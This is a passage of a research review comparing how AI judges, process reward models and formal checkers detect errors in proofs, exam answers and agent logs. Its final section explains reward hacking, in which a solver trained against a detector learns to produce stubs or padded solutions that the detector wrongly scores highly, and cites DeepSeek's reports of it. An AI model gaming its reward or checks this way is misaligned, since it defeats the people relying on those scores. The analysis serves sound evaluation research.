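Kong and colleagues trained a specialist from that model by reinforcement learning on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, they rewarded correct explanations as well as correct verdicts. The specialist checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On a held-out set of proofs, it scored 82.1 for verdicts and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest effort.

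This is the strongest result for a specialist on proofs, but it combines the effects of training and of the acceptance rule. If the untrained model made eight checks with independent errors, each at the rates in the table, it would accept 0.952⁸, or 67%, of valid proofs and reject 1 − 0.613⁸, or 98%, of invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of about 80. Real checks often share mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the rule could still account for much of the improvement. The training proofs also answer problems from the same benchmark, so the held-out proofs may not test the specialist on new problems.

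Untuned judges can do well on easier proofs with enough help. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof and a grading rubric for each olympiad problem. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. However, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 61% of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Comparisons of judges therefore need to state whether the judges had a reference proof and how hard the proofs were.

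### Formal proof checking

A third option is to write the proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and let a program check it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this is so reliable: every statement has exactly one meaning, and the proof consists of separate units with explicit premises and conclusions, so the program can check each unit independently.

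Pandit and colleagues had used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as their example of something hard to verify. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as the publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read through. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, and describe the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

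Formal checking still requires someone to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended theorem. The rest of the argument must also be written in Lean, along with all the mathematics it relies on. Barkallah and colleagues note that existing libraries lack much of what modern research needs, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

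A formal check can fail because of an error in the original proof, or only because of a bad translation or a gap in the library. Formal checking is therefore better at certifying a finished proof than at finding the wrong step in an ordinary one.

The translation work is becoming easier to automate. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best specialised formal prover solved under 19% of a set of Putnam problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% of a sample in ordinary language. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a search method that gives general models feedback from the proof checker. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it proved 86.9% of a test set of formal theorems. Five attempts per theorem had produced 175 proofs, and the search with feedback added another 37. (The problems differ from the Putnam set, so the percentages are not directly comparable.)

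#### Keeping the structure without the formal language

A prompted judge can be almost as reliable as a program when a step has a precise meaning and can be checked on its own. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with formal solvers on 2,000 steps from logic problems. The solvers reached a verdict on 1,957 of the steps, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 1,952 of those. Steps in an olympiad proof are much less self-contained.

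Barkallah and colleagues try to give ordinary proofs some of this structure. A general model rewrites the proof as small blocks in plain language, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The same model then checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct. Finally, it identifies which of the reported faults are serious. In one IMO proof, an earlier lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later block treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, and the model rejected the block.

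Using GPT-5.4 mini without fine-tuning and pooling the faults from eight runs, the block method found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. An ordinary prompt with the same number of runs found about as many but raised more false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the block method found considerably more of the errors than the ordinary prompt did. Research papers are much longer than olympiad solutions, and splitting them into blocks keeps each check short.

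## Other subjects, long traces and use as a training reward

Most of the specialists in these comparisons were trained on maths problems. They were usually tested on short solutions from solvers that had never trained against a detector. A specialist may lose its advantage when the subject changes, when the reasoning gets much longer, or when its scores are used to train a solver.

### Fourteen subjects

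In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained four verifiers from the same base model, two of them classifiers and two of them reasoning verifiers. Within each pair, one was trained on step labels and the other only on whether the final answer was right.

They trained on PRM800K for maths. For the wider test, they used ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. Most of this training data came from *VersaPRM* (2025), which had trained a step classifier on many subjects to overcome the limits of maths-only PRMs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps.

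On maths, step labels made the classifier better at choosing among solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had found, and the reasoning verifiers did even better. Across the 14 subjects, step labels did not help. The two classifiers performed about equally well, the reasoning verifier trained on step labels did worse, and the one trained on final answers did best.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to errors in the automatic step labels. When they randomly flipped some of PRM800K's human labels, the step classifier got much worse. The step-trained reasoning verifier was robust to the noise, so something else must explain its decline.

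They found one explanation in how the verifier's training data was filtered. As in ThinkPRM's recipe, a written check was kept only if every step verdict matched its label. If each verdict has a 95% chance of matching, a check of five steps is kept 77% of the time and a check of twenty steps only 36%. The verifier was therefore trained mostly on short solutions, and it tended to do worst in the subjects where the filtering left its training data least like the test data. It also had fewer training examples, about 94,000 compared with 172,000 for the verifier trained on final answers.

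Long solutions also give a step detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of a step-based score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a whole-solution score stays bounded. But their proof of the bound assumes that the variance of the whole-solution verifier's error has a limit that does not depend on length, which is assuming much of the conclusion. Their measurements give the theory mixed support. The step-trained reasoning verifier gained less over a majority vote in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the step classifier's gain was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.06).

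All these scores depend on final answers, which puts step detectors at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues separately tested verifiers on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The step-trained verifiers did especially badly, but the correct verdict in that test was to accept the solution, whereas on ProcessBench itself, a detector gets credit for reporting the wrong step. The study is good evidence that whole-solution verifiers are better at picking answers across many subjects, but weak evidence about finding errors. It did not include a prompted judge.

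### Science problems with images

*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares tuned models with prompted ones. Its test has 50,118 human step labels on solutions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology, and some of the problems include images. Each judge also receives the correct final answer. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on about 173,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of steps each judge assessed correctly, then how often it identified the type of error.

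| Judge | Steps | All error types | Misread image | Misunderstood question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untuned | 11.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tuned | 81.3 | 39.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, untuned | 25.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, tuned | 84.5 | 45.4 | 31.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 85.1 | 44.9 | 9.6 | 30.1 |

The step scores make the gain from tuning look larger than it is. About 22% of the steps are wrong, so a judge that approved every step would score about 78%. A judge that rejected every step would score about 22%, twice the untuned Qwen model's score, so many of that model's outputs probably contained no usable verdict. Much of its 70-point gain must come from learning to answer in the right format.

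Results by error type are better evidence of skill. The tuned InternVL model matched GPT-4o overall and was well ahead at detecting errors from misread images. But it recognised only 3% of errors from misunderstood questions, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had also produced the training data, by inserting errors into correct solutions and labelling the steps of real ones, so tuning mostly brought the models closer to GPT-4o's own performance.

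Ai and colleagues also trained the models to solve each problem before judging a given solution to it. This added 1.1 points to the InternVL model's overall step score and 3.4 points on a collection of competition problems not in its training data.

### Marking exams

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested current models on student code from two university exams, one in computer vision and one in machine learning. The models had to give marks, not locate a wrong step, and they had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

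Two people had marked every script, and their marks on the 35-point computer vision exam differed by 2.61 on average. With a neutral prompt and no tuning, Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of the two marks by 1.64, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.86 and GPT-5.5 by 2.43. This comparison favours the models, because averaging two marks cancels some of the graders' individual errors. A stricter test compared each model with the two graders separately. Both Gemini models agreed with the graders better than the graders agreed with each other, GPT-5.5 did about as well as a human grader, and Claude Opus 5 did worse.

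With a neutral prompt, none of the 17 untuned open models reached human level on this exam. Habibullah and colleagues then fine-tuned five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on about 3,900 marked answers from both exams. On new scripts, all five did at least as well as a human grader.

Some of this skill carried over to the other exam. Models tuned only on the machine learning exam had an average error of 3.57 on the computer vision exam, compared with 5.54 before tuning and 1.90 for models tuned on the computer vision exam. Tuning on the other course's exam therefore gave only a little over half the improvement, even though both courses were in the same field.

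Tuning also made the models less sensitive to the prompt. A short preamble asking for harsh marking made 14 of the 17 untuned open models unusable on the computer vision exam, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The preamble's one-sentence ban on partial credit for code that doesn't run was enough to make two models stop grading. Harsh prompts changed the tuned models' average error by at most 0.32 marks.

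### When the solver changes its mind

In long reasoning, a solver often tries an idea, notices a problem and starts again. Suppose the solver of the cosine problem writes the false formula, tries it on 30°, sees that it fails, switches to the correct one and gets 152. The false formula is still the first error, but the final argument doesn't depend on it. A detector that stops at the false formula has found a real but harmless mistake. If it reads on, it has to work out whether the solver dropped the formula or only wrote "wait" and kept using it.

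*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, which tests whether models can find every error in a solution instead of only the first. It has 1,236 solutions from three reasoning models, covering maths, programming, science and general reasoning, with an average length of about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections that each deal with one subtask, about 16 per solution. People then marked whether each section contained an error, helped to reach the answer, changed strategy or reconsidered earlier work. About two thirds of the reconsiderations were useless.

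The table shows the share of flawed sections that each detector found, the share of its flags that were correct, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. He and colleagues calculated each figure per solution and then averaged across solutions.

| Detector | Errors found | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
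| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The best prompted judge was 11 points ahead of the best PRM, but most of the other judges did no better than that PRM. The ranking also differs greatly from that on ProcessBench, where o1-mini led by a wide margin. The Qwen PRMs did not generally do worse outside maths. The larger one scored 24 on maths, 31 on science and 36 on general reasoning.

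He and colleagues flagged a section if its PRM score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. This rule probably lowered the F1 of some PRMs. The Skywork PRM had an F1 of 2.2, yet the section it scored lowest was wrong about 32% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the figure was 49%.

The prompted judges got clearly worse as solutions grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. The PRMs were steadier, though their scores were lower to begin with. He et al. think the difference arises because a PRM scores sections in sequence, while a judge processes the whole text at once.

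### Pooling several judges

A judge that overlooks errors in a long text can read it again, or several judges can combine what they find. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had three copies of GPT-OSS-120B each list the faults in a solution, giving the step number, severity and a supporting quotation for each. The copies then discussed their lists under a moderator, which was given the discussion but not the solution. The table shows balanced F1 for judging single steps on Hard2Verify.

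| Judge | Balanced F1 | Cost for 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | – |
| Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, with discussion | 82.3 | $12.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | $79.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | – |

The panel beat three of the four frontier models by 8 to 13 points and nearly matched GPT-5.4. The panel also scored 13 points more than its best member alone. On DeltaBench it scored 61.5, compared with 58.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

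Discussion accounts for little of this gain. Accepting every error that any judge listed worked almost as well as discussion, and it worked better in two of the six panels that Wang and colleagues tried. A majority vote did much worse because the judges seldom listed exactly the same step. Each judge missed many errors but was usually right about those it reported, so combining the lists helped more than requiring agreement. Combining them could easily do harm if the judges raised many false alarms.

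This comparison included no specialists. The best PRM in the original Hard2Verify tests scored 60.3 for single steps, but nobody has tested combining the findings of three reasoning verifiers in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the fault lists are useful. A panel of four open models checked 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME competition, which averaged about 13,000 tokens each. It flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also a third of those with right answers. Some of those flags may point to real mistakes that the solver later corrected. The solver then tried the flagged problems again. Given only the locations of the faults, it got 71.2% right, and with a description of each fault it got 76.2% right. (It had been right on 57.6% of them before. Some of the improvement may come simply from having a second try.)

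### Logs of AI agents

An agent's log mixes reasoning with actions and their outputs, such as search results or error messages. A detector usually has to find the decisive error, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest critical error that made the run fail. The paper describes AgenTracer, a specialist trained for this task on about 2,500 failed runs with step labels. To avoid the work of labeling steps, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) trains a detector on failed runs without marking where they went wrong.

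Finding the step where a run failed remains hard. *CatchBench* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 126 runs that had gone wrong naturally. The detectors picked the failing step in between 5% and 45% of the runs, compared with 12% for random choice. A prompted judge also needs to work through the log. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found that a judge given only the user's request and the agent's reply missed faults that the same model could find when told to check each step.

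Specialists can appear to solve the task without checking anything. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models on failed runs of an agent that plays text games. The data's creators had made each run fail by inserting an instruction at one step. The tuned models found the faulty step in at least 99.7% of runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%.

However, inserting the error had left the agent's log with no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the smaller tuned model lost 98 to 99 points and the larger one lost 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

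Even then, the larger tuned model was about 10 points ahead of GPT-4.1. That lead doesn't prove the model was checking the steps, because the wording also revealed the error. A simple classifier that saw only one step at a time had found every faulty step in the original logs, and its score fell by only 9 points after the change.

Another dataset in the same study contains both inserted errors and natural failures. The table shows the percentage of failures for which each detector identified the right step.

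| Detector | Inserted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, current step only | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Trained probe, all steps so far | 77.8 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9 | 54.5 |

The trained probe has the highest average, but only because two thirds of the failures were inserted. On natural failures, both prompted judges scored more than 20 points higher. The type of task may explain some of this, because all the coding failures were inserted and most of the agentic ones were natural. Among the agentic tasks alone, the probe's advantage on inserted failures was 9 points rather than 47. That subset has only 68 failures, too few to settle the question.

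### Training a solver against a detector

When a detector supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the solver also learns to produce solutions that the detector scores highly by mistake. This can happen without any intent, because if the solver occasionally produces such a solution, the reward makes similar ones more likely.

Suppose a detector gives ordinary solutions an average score of 0.60, but gives 0.99 to a single true sentence that never reaches an answer. At first, the solver writes such a stub once in 100 attempts. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of a response by e raised to the power of its reward. After k rounds, the odds of a stub against an ordinary solution are

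$$\frac{1}{99}\,e^{k(0.99-0.60)}$$

These odds exceed 1 after 12 rounds, so by then most responses are stubs. On a fixed test, the same flaw would affect one solution in 100 and barely change the detector's score. A good result on ProcessBench therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector is safe to use as a reward.

DeepSeek gave up on PRMs early in its work on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model-based reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and dealing with this requires retraining the reward model. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

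DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes reward hacking with a different kind of reward model, which scored helpfulness. The solver learned to write responses that the reward model rated highly but people would not prefer, and its performance on complex reasoning could suffer.

Later experiments support the warning about reward hacking, but "inevitably" may be too strong. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a PRM trained on human labels broke down quickly as a reward, while the unsupervised one lasted longer and in some runs showed no sign of exploitation. As a safeguard, these runs already rewarded a solution roughly according to its worst step, because a solver could raise the sum of the step scores by padding the solution with trivial correct steps. Adding an answer-key reward for 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent exploitation either. With Qwen2.5-7B as the solver,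 at least one run still went wrong with each PRM.

None of these experiments trained a solver directly against a prompted judge. The closest evidence is that the unsupervised PRM, which learned from a general model's own judgments, was relatively robust. On the other hand, some prompted judges are so lenient that a solver could get flawed reasoning accepted with little searching. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted most of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*.

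Wang and colleagues suggest using their panel of open models as a training reward, partly because of legal and practical limits on using closed models to train others. They have not yet tested it in that role, and *VersaPRM* also leaves its use in reinforcement learning to future work. If a solver started to exploit a prompted judge, developers could change the prompt or switch to another model. A specialist would probably need retraining with new labels on the solver's latest mistakes, and DeepSeek wanted to avoid such retraining.
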